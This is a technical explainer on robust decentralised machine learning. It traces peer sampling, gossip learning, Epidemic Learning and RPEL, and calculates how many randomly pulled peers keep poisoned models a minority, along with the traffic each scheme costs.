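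One test graph is a line of nine honest nodes, all linked to the same poisoned node. The global share of poisoned nodes is 1/10, but the local share at either end of the line is 1/3. Since the errors grow with the square of these shares, the robust rules' error would be about 11 times larger, constants aside. When each node held images of different classes, plain averaging was the most accurate method on this graph, and the trimmed mean and IOS lost much of their accuracy. When the nodes had similar data, IOS was better than plain averaging.

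Plain averaging also beat the robust rules when the nodes had very different data and the poisoned node separated two parts of a line, as X does in the earlier drawing. The poisoned node still relays genuine information, which the robust rules may discard. But a node that controls its own messages can move a plain average anywhere, so the result is useful only where attackers can corrupt labels and not software. Peng and colleagues proved the result for exact gradients, though their experiments with SGD on larger networks followed the same pattern.

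### When the graph cannot change

Sensors with short-range radios can reach only nearby nodes directly, so sampling peers at random from the whole network would require relaying messages. On a ring of 100 nodes, a random peer is on average 25 links away, so fetching 15 models would take about 380 transfers per node in every round, and an attacker along the way could drop the messages. CS+ or GTS with as many links as the hardware allows is a better choice for such networks. Placement also becomes part of the defence, because an operator can protect the nodes that keep the network connected, or add links where the honest subgraph would otherwise be disconnected.

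Fixed neighbours can also verify each other's identity once and keep the same list, so attackers have no peer selection to manipulate. Over the internet, though, almost any node can reach any other directly, so a node doesn't have to keep its original neighbours. If it draws new peers at random every round, an attacker can't surround it for the whole of training.

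## From pushing models at random to pulling them, 2004 to 2025

A node has to know which other nodes exist before it can draw a peer at random. A hundred hospitals can share a list. In a large open network, a complete list is hard to keep up to date because many nodes stay connected for only minutes or an hour. Researchers in distributed computing worked on this problem several years before anyone trained models with random peers, and they assumed that every node was honest.

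### Random peers without a full list

Jelasity, Guerraoui and colleagues (2004), in *The Peer Sampling Service*, proposed a separate service, run by the nodes themselves, that returns a peer's address whenever a program requests one. In the version in *Gossip-based Peer Sampling* (Jelasity, Voulgaris and colleagues, 2007), each node keeps a short list of addresses and the age of each entry. At regular intervals, it picks a peer from the list and sends that peer its own address, with age zero, and a random part of the list. The peer replies in the same way. Both nodes merge what they received into their lists, remove duplicates and cut the result back to the original length, for example by dropping the oldest entries. A node that has left the network stops sending out its address, so its old entries soon disappear from other nodes' lists. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, each list held only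 30 addresses.

The peers a single node gets look random to it. When Jelasity and colleagues tested one node's sequence of peers as if it were the output of a random number generator, it passed almost all of a demanding set of statistical tests. However, the draws of different nodes are correlated, partly because two nodes that have just exchanged lists can hold many of the same addresses. Jelasity and colleagues had already concluded in 2004 that none of the protocols they tested sampled uniformly.

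They also compared push, where the sender chooses who receives its information, with pull, where the receiver chooses whose information it fetches. The service needs both to maintain address lists. When 10,000 nodes joined through the same contact and could only push, the network split into disconnected groups in every run of one protocol variant. If nodes can only pull, a node that has dropped off everyone's list has no way to announce itself. Pull alone can work for models, because a node that already has its peers' addresses can learn from them without announcing itself.

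### Gossip learning

Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2011), in *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data*, used peer sampling for training. They considered an extreme case in which every node has a single data record, such as one person's profile, so no node can train a useful model alone. Each node therefore sends its latest model to one random peer at regular intervals. In one version, the receiver averages the incoming model with the one it received before, takes an SGD step on its own record and keeps the result as its latest model. The same messages can carry the addresses for peer sampling.

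Averaging makes this fast. A linear model predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, so averaging the weights of ten linear models gives the same output as averaging their predictions. A merged model therefore behaves roughly like a vote among all the models that went into it. The number of models in the vote can double with every merge, while the message stays the size of one model. In simulations, the merged models learned several orders of magnitude faster than a single model that visited one record after another.

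Ormándi and colleagues also tested the method with half of all messages lost and the rest delayed by up to ten intervals. The models still learned, though more slowly, mostly because of the delays. But tolerating lost messages does not protect the method against false ones. Each merge gives the incoming model half the weight, so a single attacker can move the result anywhere.

### Epidemic Learning

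Gossip learning had no convergence proof for neural networks. *Epidemic Learning* (de Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gave one for a related algorithm that runs in synchronous rounds. In each round, every node takes an SGD step, sends the resulting model to $s$ newly chosen random peers and waits for the models that others send to it. It then replaces its model with the plain average of its own and those it received.

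The algorithm has two variants, which differ in how nodes choose their peers. In EL-Oracle, the nodes form a random graph in which each has exactly $s$ neighbours, and neighbours exchange models in both directions. This spreads the load evenly, but the nodes have to coordinate. In the experiments, a central coordinator drew the graph, although decentralised training is supposed to avoid relying on one.

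In EL-Local, each node draws its $s$ recipients independently, so the nodes don't need to coordinate. Every node still sends $s$ models, but the number it receives varies. In simulations with 10,000 nodes and $s=13$, nodes received fewer than 22 models in 99% of rounds. With 100 nodes, on average about 5% receive no models in each round when $s=3$, and fewer than 0.1% when $s=7$.

### Why changing partners mix information faster

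Suppose each node exchanges models with two others per round. On a fixed ring, a node's model can contain contributions from at most 9 nodes after four rounds, because information moves only one step per round. With two new random partners every round, the model can contain contributions from up to 81.

The effect on disagreement follows from ordinary sampling theory. In EL-Oracle, each node averages $s+1$ models, its own and $s$ others, which together amount to a random sample from all $n$. If $V$ is the mean squared distance of the models from their average, then one exchange reduces it on average to $\alpha_s V$, where

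$$\alpha_s=\frac{1}{s+1}\left(1-\frac{s}{n-1}\right).$$

With 96 nodes and $s=7$, $\alpha_s$ is 0.116, so each exchange removes 88% of the squared disagreement. This holds for any pattern of disagreement, because the draw doesn't depend on the models. On a fixed graph, the first exchange may remove as much. The remaining disagreement is mostly between parts of the graph with few links between them, and the next exchange has to use the same links. On a typical random graph with seven fixed neighbours per node, each exchange leaves about half of this disagreement in place.

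De Vos and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, the squared gradient, averaged over nodes and rounds, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{nT}}+\sqrt[3]{\frac{\alpha_s(\sigma^2+G^2)}{T^2}}+\frac{1}{T},$$

leaving out factors that depend on the loss function. The first term is what $n$ nodes would achieve with perfect averaging, and here twice as many nodes need half as many rounds. The second term is the cost of disagreement. It shrinks faster as $T$ grows, so it matters only during an initial stretch that researchers call the transient rounds.

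To find out how long this stretch lasts, treat $\sigma^2$ and $G^2$ as constants and $\alpha_s$ as $1/s$. The first term is larger than the second once $1/\sqrt{nT}$ exceeds $1/\sqrt[3]{sT^2}$. Raising both sides to the sixth power gives $1/(n^3T^3) > 1/(s^2T^4)$, or

$$T>\frac{n^3}{s^2}.$$

Doubling the number of peers therefore cuts the bound on the transient rounds to a quarter. The best earlier bound was of order $n^3$, which specially designed fixed graphs reach with about $\log n$ neighbours per node. For a ring, the bound is of order $n^{11}$. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a training run. For 96 nodes and $s=7$, $n^3/s^2$ is about 18,000 rounds, while the experiments showed a clear benefit within 3,000.

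EL-Local has a bound of the same order, with one additional source of error. EL-Oracle's exchange leaves the average of all models unchanged, but EL-Local's does so only in expectation, because a model gets more weight when it reaches nodes that received few others. This adds a share of $G^2$ to the noise in the first term, and that share shrinks as $s$ grows.

### Results with 96 honest nodes

De Vos and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 96 nodes that held very different data. The table shows each method's best accuracy within 3,000 rounds, and how much data each node sent before the method reached 64.32%, the best accuracy reached on an ordinary fixed graph.

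| Method | Best accuracy | Data sent per node to reach 64.32% |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 68.67% | 30.54 GiB |
| EL-Oracle, 7 peers | 66.56% | 4.12 GiB |
| EL-Local, 7 peers | 66.14% | 4.37 GiB |
| Fixed random graph, 7 neighbours | 64.32% | 7.03 GiB |
| Fixed graph designed for fast mixing, 8 neighbours | 62.72% | not reached |

EL-Oracle was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the fixed random graph for the same traffic, and it reached the fixed graph's best accuracy with 1.7 times less traffic. EL-Local came close to EL-Oracle without a coordinator. All-to-all exchange was still more accurate, so exchanging models with seven random peers doesn't fully replace exchanging them with all 95.

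Changing partners also protects against a badly connected graph. In a separate comparison, de Vos and colleagues divided the nodes into two groups joined by only two links. Training on this fixed graph reached 61.8%, compared with 63.4% on an ordinary random graph and 65.3% with Epidemic Learning.

### Choosing peers by how much they differ

A random peer may add little because its data are much like the node's own. *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (Cox, Ioannou and Decouchant, 2026) therefore proposes Morph, in which nodes prefer peers whose data seem different. Nodes can't inspect each other's data, so they compare models layer by layer. The less two models point in the same direction, the more likely one node is to request the other's model. For peers it hasn't heard from, a node estimates the similarity from what intermediate nodes report. It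 also adds a few random peers, because the network could otherwise split into separate clusters. In simulations with up to 2,000 nodes, two random peers per node were enough.

With 100 nodes and three peers each, Morph reached 68.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.8% for Epidemic Learning and 69.3% for all-to-all exchange. The comparison may be unfair to Epidemic Learning, because Cox and colleagues counted an average of 14 nodes per round that received no model, when uniform draws should leave only about 5. With seven peers, their fixed graph was also more accurate than Epidemic Learning, whereas de Vos and colleagues found the opposite.

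Morph uses plain averaging, and Cox and colleagues didn't test it with attackers. Its preference for unusual models would probably help an attacker, who could make many nodes request its model by making that model unlike theirs or by reporting false similarities. A uniform draw gives an attacker no such influence, because it ignores what the peers send.

### Why push fails under attack

Replacing the plain average in Epidemic Learning with a robust rule isn't enough to make it safe. Suppose each node sends its model to $s = 15$ random peers and a tenth of the nodes are attackers. In a network of 100, each of the 89 other honest nodes sends its model to a given honest node with probability 15/99, so the node receives about 13.5 honest models on average. In a network of 1,000, the average is still about 13.5, because there are about ten times as many honest senders but each is about a tenth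 as likely to pick this node.

Each attacker can ignore the limit of 15 and send a false model to every honest node in every round. A receiver can't tell whether the sender picked it at random. When nodes pull models instead, each node receives them only from the peers it has chosen, so attackers can't increase the number of false models it receives by sending more.

| Nodes | Attackers | Push: honest models received | Push: false models received | Push: false share | Pull: false models among 15 | Pull: false share |
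|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 13.5 | 10 | 43% | 1.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13.5 | 100 | 88% | 1.5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 13.5 | 1,000 | 99% | 1.5 | 10% |

With about 150 nodes or more, false models outnumber honest ones at a typical node, and no aggregation rule can help. Even with 100 nodes, the number of honest models varies so much between nodes that, in any given round, about 12% of honest nodes have at least as many false models as honest ones, counting their own as honest.

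In all-to-all exchange, each node receives models from every attacker but also from every honest node, so the attackers remain a minority. In random push, honest nodes send only to a random sample of peers, while attackers can ignore the protocol and still send to every node.

Capping the number of models a node accepts doesn't solve this. De Vos and colleagues suggest a cap to even out the load among honest nodes. Under attack, a node that accepts 15 models at random out of 113 would get about 13 false ones, and if it accepts the first 15 to arrive, fast attackers can supply nearly all of them. EL-Oracle would prevent the flood, since each node knows its neighbours for the round and can ignore everyone else, but the nodes must trust whoever draws the graph. With pull, each node can pick its own peers and needs to trust only its own random numbers and its list of addresses.

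### RPEL step by step

El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui built their algorithm of October 2025, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), on this difference. Before training, the designer sets the number of rounds $T$, the sample size $s$, the learning rate $\eta$, the momentum coefficient $\beta$, an aggregation rule $R$ and the number $\hat b$ of attackers that the rule must withstand in one sample. In round $t$, every honest node $i$ then does the following:

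1. It draws a random data point $\xi_i^t$ from its own data and computes the gradient $g_i^t=\nabla \ell(x_i^t,\xi_i^t)$.
2. It adds this gradient to its running average, the local momentum: $m_i^t=(1-\beta)\,g_i^t+\beta\, m_i^{t-1}$.
3. It takes a step to an intermediate model, $x_i^{t+1/2}=x_i^t-\eta\, m_i^t$. The "half" in the index means that the round is only half finished.
4. It draws a new set $S_i^t$ of $s$ other nodes, uniformly at random.
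5. It pulls the intermediate model $x_j^{t+1/2}$ from each node $j$ in that set. An attacker in the set can send anything.
6. It applies the robust rule to these $s$ models and its own, and the result is $x_i^{t+1}$, its model for the next round.

After the last round, each node outputs one of its $T$ models, chosen at random, because the theorem bounds the average squared gradient over all rounds and gives no separate bound for the last one. In practice, people would normally keep the final model or the one that did best on test data.

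Here is one round with a single parameter. A node's model is 1.00, its momentum is 0.20 and its new gradient is 0.40. With $\beta=0.9$, the momentum becomes $0.04+0.18=0.22$, and with $\eta=0.5$ the intermediate model is $1.00-0.11=0.89$. The node draws four peers and pulls 5.00 from an attacker and 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97 from the other three. It now has five values, including its own, and $\hat b$ is 1.

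El Mrini and colleagues use nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean in their experiments. Mixing replaces each of the four honest values with their average, 0.91, and the attacker's value with 1.95. Trimming removes the 1.95 and one copy of 0.91, so the node starts the next round at 0.91. Another honest node draws different peers and may end up with a slightly different value. As in MoNNA, the exchange only has to keep shrinking the nodes' disagreement, and no step forces them to agree.

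For the last step, RPEL's theory allows any rule with a small enough robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which treats the node's own model the same as the other $s$ models. MoNNA instead uses the node's own model as the reference point and discards the models furthest from it. RPEL's rule has to withstand an attackers' share of $\hat b/(s+1)$, which El Mrini and colleagues call the effective adversarial fraction. This fraction must be below one half and, as when a server samples clients, it is larger than the attackers' share of the network.

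### How it differs from sampling at a server

RPEL and FedRo, the server method described earlier, both apply a robust rule to a random sample. FedRo uses the sample to choose which clients train, while in RPEL every honest node trains in every round and the sample determines only which peers' models it pulls.

Because of this, RPEL can use local momentum, which FedRo cannot use. The nodes exchange only their models and do not share their momentum.

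With 90 honest nodes, RPEL also makes 90 independent draws per round, while the server makes one. The attackers can prepare a separate false model for each node that picked an attacker.

### What RPEL assumes

El Mrini and colleagues assume that all nodes share a clock and finish each round together. Every honest node must answer a request promptly, so a missing answer can come only from an attacker. On real networks, some honest nodes are slow, so attackers can hide among them by delaying their answers. El Mrini and colleagues leave this problem open.

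They also assume that any node can reach any other equally easily. That is reasonable for hospitals with ordinary internet connections. Home computers behind routers that block incoming requests are harder to reach, and the fixed-graph methods suit short-range sensors better, as El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge.

Each node must draw its peers uniformly from all other nodes, and the proof also relies on different nodes drawing independently. This is easy if every node has a complete and correct list of addresses. For 1,000 nodes, the list takes up a few dozen kilobytes, which is negligible next to a 2-gigabyte model. A large network with nodes joining and leaving would need a peer sampler, but the samplers that Jelasity and colleagues studied give correlated draws even when every node is honest, and the proof doesn't cover correlated draws. Attackers who manipulate the sampler can skew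 the draws further by appearing in it far more often than their share of the network.

Finally, the designer needs to know $b$, or at least a reliable upper limit on it, to choose $s$ and $\hat b$. In a consortium of known institutions, the designer has to judge how many members might be compromised at once. In an open network, where one person can register any number of nodes, $b$ has no obvious limit.

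### Counting the traffic

These counts treat each model sent from one machine to another as one transfer and ignore requests, which are tiny. With 100 nodes, RPEL with $s=15$ takes 1,500 transfers per round, about 15% of the 9,900 that all-to-all exchange needs. A server that samples 15 clients takes only 30, two per client.

A round can't finish before the busiest node does, so the load on each node matters as well as the total traffic. The table counts the models that each node sends and receives. The row for a fixed graph uses 20 neighbours per node, the minimum that El Mrini and colleagues give for 10 attackers among 100 nodes.

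| Arrangement, 100 nodes | Transfers per round | Transfers at the busiest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Server, all clients | 200 | 200 |
| Server, 15 sampled clients | 30 | 30 |
| All-to-all | 9,900 | 198 |
| Fixed graph, 20 neighbours | 2,000 | 40 |
| RPEL, 15 peers | 1,500 | about 39 |

An average RPEL node receives 15 models and sends 15, so it carries the same load as the server that samples 15 clients. Every node receives exactly 15, but the number it sends depends on how many other nodes draw it. Among 100 nodes, the busiest typically sends about 24.

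With a 2-gigabyte model and connections of one gigabit per second in each direction, an RPEL node needs 4 minutes to download its 15 models. The busiest node needs a little over 6 minutes for its uploads, which can run at the same time as its downloads. A server needs 4 minutes to send out the model and, once the clients have trained, another 4 to collect the results. All-to-all exchange takes 26 minutes. RPEL moves 50 times as much data as the sampling server, but its rounds take no longer if every participant has a connection as good as the server's. For phones on a mobile network, transferring 30 gigabytes in each direction per round is not feasible.

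Part of RPEL's additional traffic supports additional training. All 100 nodes take an SGD step in each RPEL round, while only the 15 sampled nodes do so with a server. RPEL uses 15 transfers per participating node and the server uses 2, so the real difference is closer to a factor of 7.5 than to 50. Both RPEL nodes and the server's clients can reduce traffic further by taking several SGD steps between exchanges.

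Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity (2019) compared gossip learning with federated averaging at equal total traffic in *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning*. With 100 and 1,000 nodes, gossip learning learned faster whenever the data were spread evenly, and did about as well overall. The experiments gave the server unlimited bandwidth, which favours federated averaging, and used small linear classifiers and only honest nodes. In gossip learning each node sends a single model at a time, so the result doesn't carry over to RPEL, which has to fetch many models per round to outvote attackers.

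RPEL's advantage over all-to-all exchange increases with network size. If $s$ could stay at 15, RPEL would take 15,000 transfers among 1,000 nodes, compared with 999,000 for all-to-all exchange, but $s$ has to grow slightly because more nodes make more draws. A sampling server's traffic hardly depends on network size, so RPEL falls further behind it in total traffic as the network grows.

Pulling also allows one kind of flooding, because the algorithm doesn't limit how many models an attacker may request. If all 10 attackers request a model from every honest node in every round, an honest node sends about 23 models on average instead of 15. With 100 attackers among 1,000 nodes, it sends about 113. These requests can slow training, but they can't introduce false models. A cap on uploads would protect a node's connection, but some honest requests would go unanswered.

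All the figures for RPEL are proportional to the sample size $s$, so the saving depends on how small $s$ can safely be. A sample of 15 peers includes 1.5 attackers on average, but a node that draws eight or more of the 10 attackers has at least as many false models as honest ones.

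## How many random peers are enough

With 15 random peers, a node very rarely draws eight or more of the 10 attackers. But 90 honest nodes training for 200 rounds draw 18,000 samples, and RPEL's guarantee requires every sample to contain fewer than eight attackers. The sample size $s$ must therefore make even one bad sample unlikely over the whole run.

### Attackers in one sample

An honest node draws $s$ different peers from the $n-1$ other nodes, of which $b$ are attackers. The number $X$ of attackers it gets follows the hypergeometric distribution:

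$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{b}{k}\binom{n-1-b}{s-k}}{\binom{n-1}{s}}.$$

The numerator counts the samples with exactly $k$ attackers, and the denominator counts all possible samples. The mean number of attackers in a sample is $sb/(n-1)$, which is about 1.5 for $n=100$, $b=10$ and $s=15$. The table gives the chance of drawing many more than that.

| Attackers in the sample | Chance for one sample | Expected number among 18,000 samples |
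|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4.2% | 760 |
| 5 or more | 0.66% | 119 |
| 6 or more | 0.066% | 12 |
| 7 or more | 0.0041% | 0.73 |
| 8 or more | 0.00015% | 0.026 |

These numbers are the same whichever 10 nodes are the attackers, because every node is equally likely to be drawn. On a fixed graph, an attacker gains a lot by choosing which nodes to corrupt. The attackers here could change from round to round, as long as there are never more than 10 and they are chosen before the nodes draw their peers.

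*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) uses the same model for a server whose clients come and go, such as satellites. For large populations, it replaces the hypergeometric distribution with the simpler binomial one, which gives each draw an independent $b/n$ chance of picking an attacker. It recommends the exact formula for small populations. In this example, the binomial formula makes drawing eight or more of the 10 attackers about 25 times as likely as it really is, because it ignores that a node that has already drawn seven has only three left to draw.

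### Every sample of every honest node

RPEL's guarantee needs the limit of $\hat b$ attackers per sample to hold for every honest node in every round. El Mrini and colleagues call this event $\Gamma$:

$$\Gamma=\{\text{for all } t\le T \text{ and all } i\in H:\; b_i^t\le \hat b\},$$

where $b_i^t$ is the number of attackers that node $i$ draws in round $t$. The simplest way to bound the chance that $\Gamma$ fails is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one bad event is no more than the sum of the individual chances. There are $T|H|$ samples, so

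$$P(\Gamma\text{ fails})\le T\,|H|\;P(X>\hat b).$$

With $\hat b=7$, this gives 18,000 × 0.00000147, or 2.6%. The exact value for independent draws, $1-(1-P(X>\hat b))^{T|H|}$, is also 2.6%, so the union bound loses almost nothing here. It has the further advantage of not requiring independence. Two nodes' samples may be correlated, as they are with real peer samplers, provided each sample is uniform on its own. (The convergence proof does need independent samples, but for a different step.)

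With $\hat b=6$, the chance of failure would be 52%. The rule therefore has to withstand 7 attackers among 16 models, including the node's own. The effective adversarial fraction, $\hat b/(s+1)$, is 7/16 or 44%, although attackers make up only 10% of the network.

A server aggregates once per round, so its union bound has $T$ terms instead of $T|H|$. If it drew 16 of the 100 clients in each of 200 rounds, the chance of drawing eight or more attackers in at least one round would be about 0.05%. RPEL's risk is about 50 times higher because 90 nodes draw samples, although each node partly offsets the increase by including its own model, which is certain to be honest.

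In this setting, the chance that some sample has no honest majority rises from 2.6% with 10 attackers to 8.5% with 11. This change is more gradual than El Mrini and colleagues suggest when they remark that robust aggregation fails with more than 10 attackers because the effective fraction then exceeds one half.

### Why 16 peers are much safer than 15

Any rule requires at least that honest models outnumber false ones. The table shows how likely it is that at least one sample in a run of 200 rounds violates this requirement, again with 10 attackers among 100 nodes.

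| Peers | Models, with the node's own | Most attackers that leave an honest majority | Chance of a bad sample during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5 | 46% |
| 12 | 13 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 13 | 14 | 6 | 19% |
| 14 | 15 | 7 | 1.3% |
| 15 | 16 | 7 | 2.6% |
| 16 | 17 | 8 | 0.11% |
| 20 | 21 | 10 | 0 |

Going from 14 peers to 15 doubles the risk, because the extra peer may be an attacker but the node can still outvote only seven. A 16th peer raises that number to eight, and the risk falls to about a twentieth of its level at 15 peers. An even number of peers is therefore better, because counting the node itself makes the total odd, which rules out a tie.

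With 20 peers, every sample has an honest majority, since even all 10 attackers together are a minority of 21 models. In general, $s=2b$ is enough to guarantee an honest majority. El Mrini and colleagues used two such settings in their main experiments. With 6 attackers among 30 nodes and 15 peers, about 50 of the 4,800 samples in a run would contain all six attackers, but they would still make up only 6 of 16 models. With 3 attackers among 20 nodes and 6 peers, about 700 of 34,000 samples would contain all three, or 3 of 7 models. Small networks can therefore guarantee an honest majority without relying on chance. Random sampling saves much more when $2b$ is large.

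Longer training increases the risk whenever a bad sample is possible. Maric and Abbas prove that if rounds are independent and each has the same nonzero chance of a bad sample, one becomes nearly certain over enough rounds. For 100 nodes with 15 peers each, the risk rises from 2.6% over 200 rounds to 23% over 2,000. With 18 peers each, it would be 0.05% even over 2,000 rounds.

The calculation also assumes that honest nodes are always available. Maric and Abbas point out that attackers can raise their share of the participants by being online more often than honest nodes. Suppose half of the 90 honest nodes and all 10 attackers are online in each round. The attackers then make up 18% of the nodes online, and the chance that at least one sample in 200 rounds lacks an honest majority rises from 2.6% to about 85%. RPEL's theory excludes this case by requiring every honest node to answer in every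 round.

### The sufficient condition

To turn this calculation into a general formula, El Mrini and colleagues adapt the proof that Allouah and colleagues gave for sampling at a server. It starts from a standard bound on the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X\ge\hat b)\le e^{-s\,D(\hat b/s,\;b/(n-1))},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two proportions, introduced earlier for FedRo. If all the samples together may fail with probability at most $1-p$, it is enough for each to fail with probability at most $(1-p)/(T|H|)$. Setting the bound equal to that value and solving for $s$ gives their Lemma A.4. Provided that $b/n<\hat b/(s+1)<1/2$, the event $\Gamma$ holds with probability at least $p$ if

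$$s\ge\min\left\{n-1,\;\frac{\ln\big(T|H|/(1-p)\big)}{D\big(\hat b/s,\;b/(n-1)\big)}\right\}.$$

The number of samples drawn appears only inside a logarithm, so protecting many nodes requires only modestly larger samples than protecting one. For 200 rounds and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 9.9 when one node draws samples and 14.4 when 90 do, so each sample must be about 45% larger even though 90 times as many are drawn.

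For 10 attackers among 100 nodes, the smallest sample that meets the condition is 30 peers, with $\hat b=15$. This is clearly more than necessary, since a bad sample is impossible with 20 peers, and 16 are enough for 99% confidence. Most of the excess comes from the exponential bound. For eight or more attackers among 15 peers, the bound gives a probability of 0.00016, more than 100 times the exact value.

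### Why the traffic grows as n log n

If the attackers' share of the network stays the same, $|H|$ grows in proportion to $n$ and, by the formula, $s$ needs to grow only with $\log n$. Each of the $n$ nodes pulls $s$ models, so a round takes on the order of $n\log n$ transfers. With a tenth of the nodes attacking, a network ten times as large needs about 4.5 more peers per node according to the bound.

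Direct calculation shows the same slow growth. The next table gives the smallest sample that keeps an honest majority everywhere with at least 99% probability, for 10% attackers and 200 rounds.

| Nodes | Peers per node | Transfers per round | Transfers with all-to-all exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 24,000 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 300,000 | 100 million |
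| 100,000 | 34 | 3.4 million | 10 billion |

The logarithm is unavoidable because any fixed sample size fails once the network is large enough. The chance that all of a node's $s$ peers are attackers is about $(b/n)^s$, which stays above zero however large the network is. For example, if 10,000 of 100,000 nodes were attackers and each honest node drew seven peers per round, about two of the 18 million samples drawn over 200 rounds would consist entirely of attackers.

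The required sample size also depends heavily on the attackers' share. For 100,000 nodes, 200 rounds and 99% confidence, Lemma A.4 requires 42 peers with 10% attackers, 96 with 20%, 242 with 30% and 1,026 with 40%. As the share approaches one half, a random sample of a given size is more likely to contain a majority of attackers by chance.

### 30 peers or 683?

Lemma 4.1, El Mrini and colleagues' main result on sampling, gives a sufficient number of peers without using $\hat b$. The bound is the server formula for diminishing returns with $T|H|$ in place of $T$. If each node samples
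$$s \ge \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{3n}{b}, \frac{1}{(1/2-b/n)^2}\right\} \ln\frac{4T|H|}{1-p} \right\rceil + 2$$
peers, then a suitable $\hat b$ exists, $\Gamma$ holds with probability at least $p$, and $\hat b/(s+1)$ is at most a constant times $b/n$.

For 100,000 nodes, 10% attackers, 200 rounds and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 22.7 and the multiplier is 30, which gives a sample of 683 peers. El Mrini and colleagues report from simulations that 30 peers are enough for the same network and number of rounds.

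The two numbers differ so much mainly because the simulation only checked for an honest majority in every sample, while Lemma 4.1 also keeps the effective adversarial fraction close to the attackers' true share. With 34 peers, the rule has to withstand 17 attackers among 35 models, or 49%. With 100 peers, direct calculation gives 32%. With 683, Lemma A.4 allows $\hat b=125$, or 18%. The additional traffic therefore improves the guarantee for the trained model, because a lower fraction permits a smaller robustness coefficient $\kappa$.

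The factor $3n/b$ comes from this stricter aim. The proof by Allouah and colleagues sets $\hat b/s$ to about twice the attackers' share, then divides by the divergence between $2b/n$ and $b/n$, which is slightly more than a third of $b/n$. As a result, Lemma 4.1 requires larger samples when there are fewer attackers. With 1% attackers among 100,000 nodes, it requires 6,840 peers, because a small sample can't reliably show a share close to 1%. If only an honest majority is needed, Lemma A.4 requires 14 peers.

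For a fair comparison, all methods need the same aim. These are the samples that give an honest majority with 99% confidence in the network with 10% attackers:

- Direct calculation gives 34 peers.
- Lemma A.4 gives 42.
- The honest-majority threshold of Allouah and colleagues, with $T|H|$ in place of $T$, gives 47.

So the proofs ask for roughly a quarter to two fifths more than necessary, not 20 times more.

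The 30 peers used in the simulation fall slightly short of 99% confidence. A node with 30 peers loses its honest majority when it draws at least 16 attackers. By the binomial formula, which is accurate for such a large network, the chance of this is about 3.7 in a billion per sample. Over 200 rounds, 90,000 honest nodes draw 18 million samples, and the chance that attackers are the majority in at least one is 6.4%. With 34 peers, this chance falls to 0.8%. (The paper's text mentions 80,000 honest nodes, but 10% attackers leave 90,000. With 80,000, the 6.4% would be 5.7%.)

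### Choosing the sample size by simulation

Because their formula is so cautious, El Mrini and colleagues recommend choosing $s$ and $\hat b$ by simulation. No model is trained for this; a computer only draws random numbers of attackers. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate values of $s$ and the largest effective adversarial fraction $q$ that the aggregation rule can handle, such as a value just below one half.
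2. For each $s$, simulate all $T|H|$ draws of a training run and record the largest number of attackers in any sample.
3. Repeat this a few times and take the largest number across all the runs as $\hat b$.
4. Choose the smallest $s$ for which $\hat b/(s+1)$ is at most $q$.

Setting $q$ well below one half would give a larger sample and a better guarantee. The procedure always finds an answer if the list includes $s=n-1$, since every node then receives messages from all the others and the fraction is $b/n$.

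Its weakness is that it does not take a confidence level as an input. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge this but consider five or ten simulated runs enough in practice, especially in large networks, where the results vary little. But five runs without a bad sample are weak evidence. If the true chance of failure were 45%, all five runs would still be clean 5% of the time. Ten runs would all be clean equally often if the chance of failure were 26%. In the 100,000-node result, where the true risk is 6.4%, five simulations would all be clean 72% of the time.

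In the network of 100 nodes with 15 peers each, five simulated runs would give $\hat b=7$ about 85% of the time. They would give 8 about 12% of the time, in which case the designer would conclude that 15 peers are too few. In the remaining 2.5% of cases they would give 6, and the rule would then face more attackers than it can withstand in about half of all training runs.

Choosing the smallest $s$ that passes makes this problem worse, because it favours values that passed by luck. A sample size of 12 would pass all five simulations 61% of the time, even though about one training run in eleven would include a sample without an honest majority.

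Calculating the exact risk is easier than simulating it. El Mrini and colleagues mention choosing $\hat b$ for a given confidence level as a more precise alternative, but say that this would also need simulations because the hypergeometric distribution has no simple closed formula for cumulative probabilities. But a computer can just add up the terms. For eight or more of 10 attackers there are only three, and for any network there are at most $s$. The designer can then pick the smallest $\hat b$ for which

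$$\big(P(X\le\hat b)\big)^{T|H|}\ge p.$$

This takes a fraction of a second and gives the actual confidence level if the draws are uniform and independent and $b$ is correct.

### What a single bad sample does

When a server holds the only model, one sample with too many attackers can ruin it. Allouah and colleagues simulated this in one experiment by setting all the model's parameters to zero whenever the server sampled more attackers than the aggregation rule could withstand. In an experiment by Otsuka and colleagues on MNIST, half of 25 clients took part in each round. Attackers first formed a majority of the sample in the third pass through the data, and methods that used only the current sample had collapsed by the fourth.

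In RPEL, a bad sample directly affects only the node that drew it. Suppose each model has one parameter, all honest models are at 1, and the node draws eight attackers, which all send 1,000. Nearest-neighbour mixing with $\hat b=7$ averages each value with its eight nearest others, so the eight honest values become 112 and the eight false ones become 889. The trimmed mean then drops seven values from each end and averages the remaining two, which gives about 500. The attackers could move the node arbitrarily far by sending larger numbers.

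In the next round, the node draws 15 new peers, of which 1.5 on average are attackers. Its own model is now an outlier too, which makes about 2.5 bad models out of 16. This is well within the rule's limit, so the node's model moves back close to the honest ones. RPEL makes this easier by treating a node's own model the same as its peers' models.

About 13 of the other 89 honest nodes would pull the damaged model in that round, and for them it acts like a model from an eleventh attacker. The chance that this leaves any of them without an honest majority is about 0.04%, so a chain reaction is unlikely.

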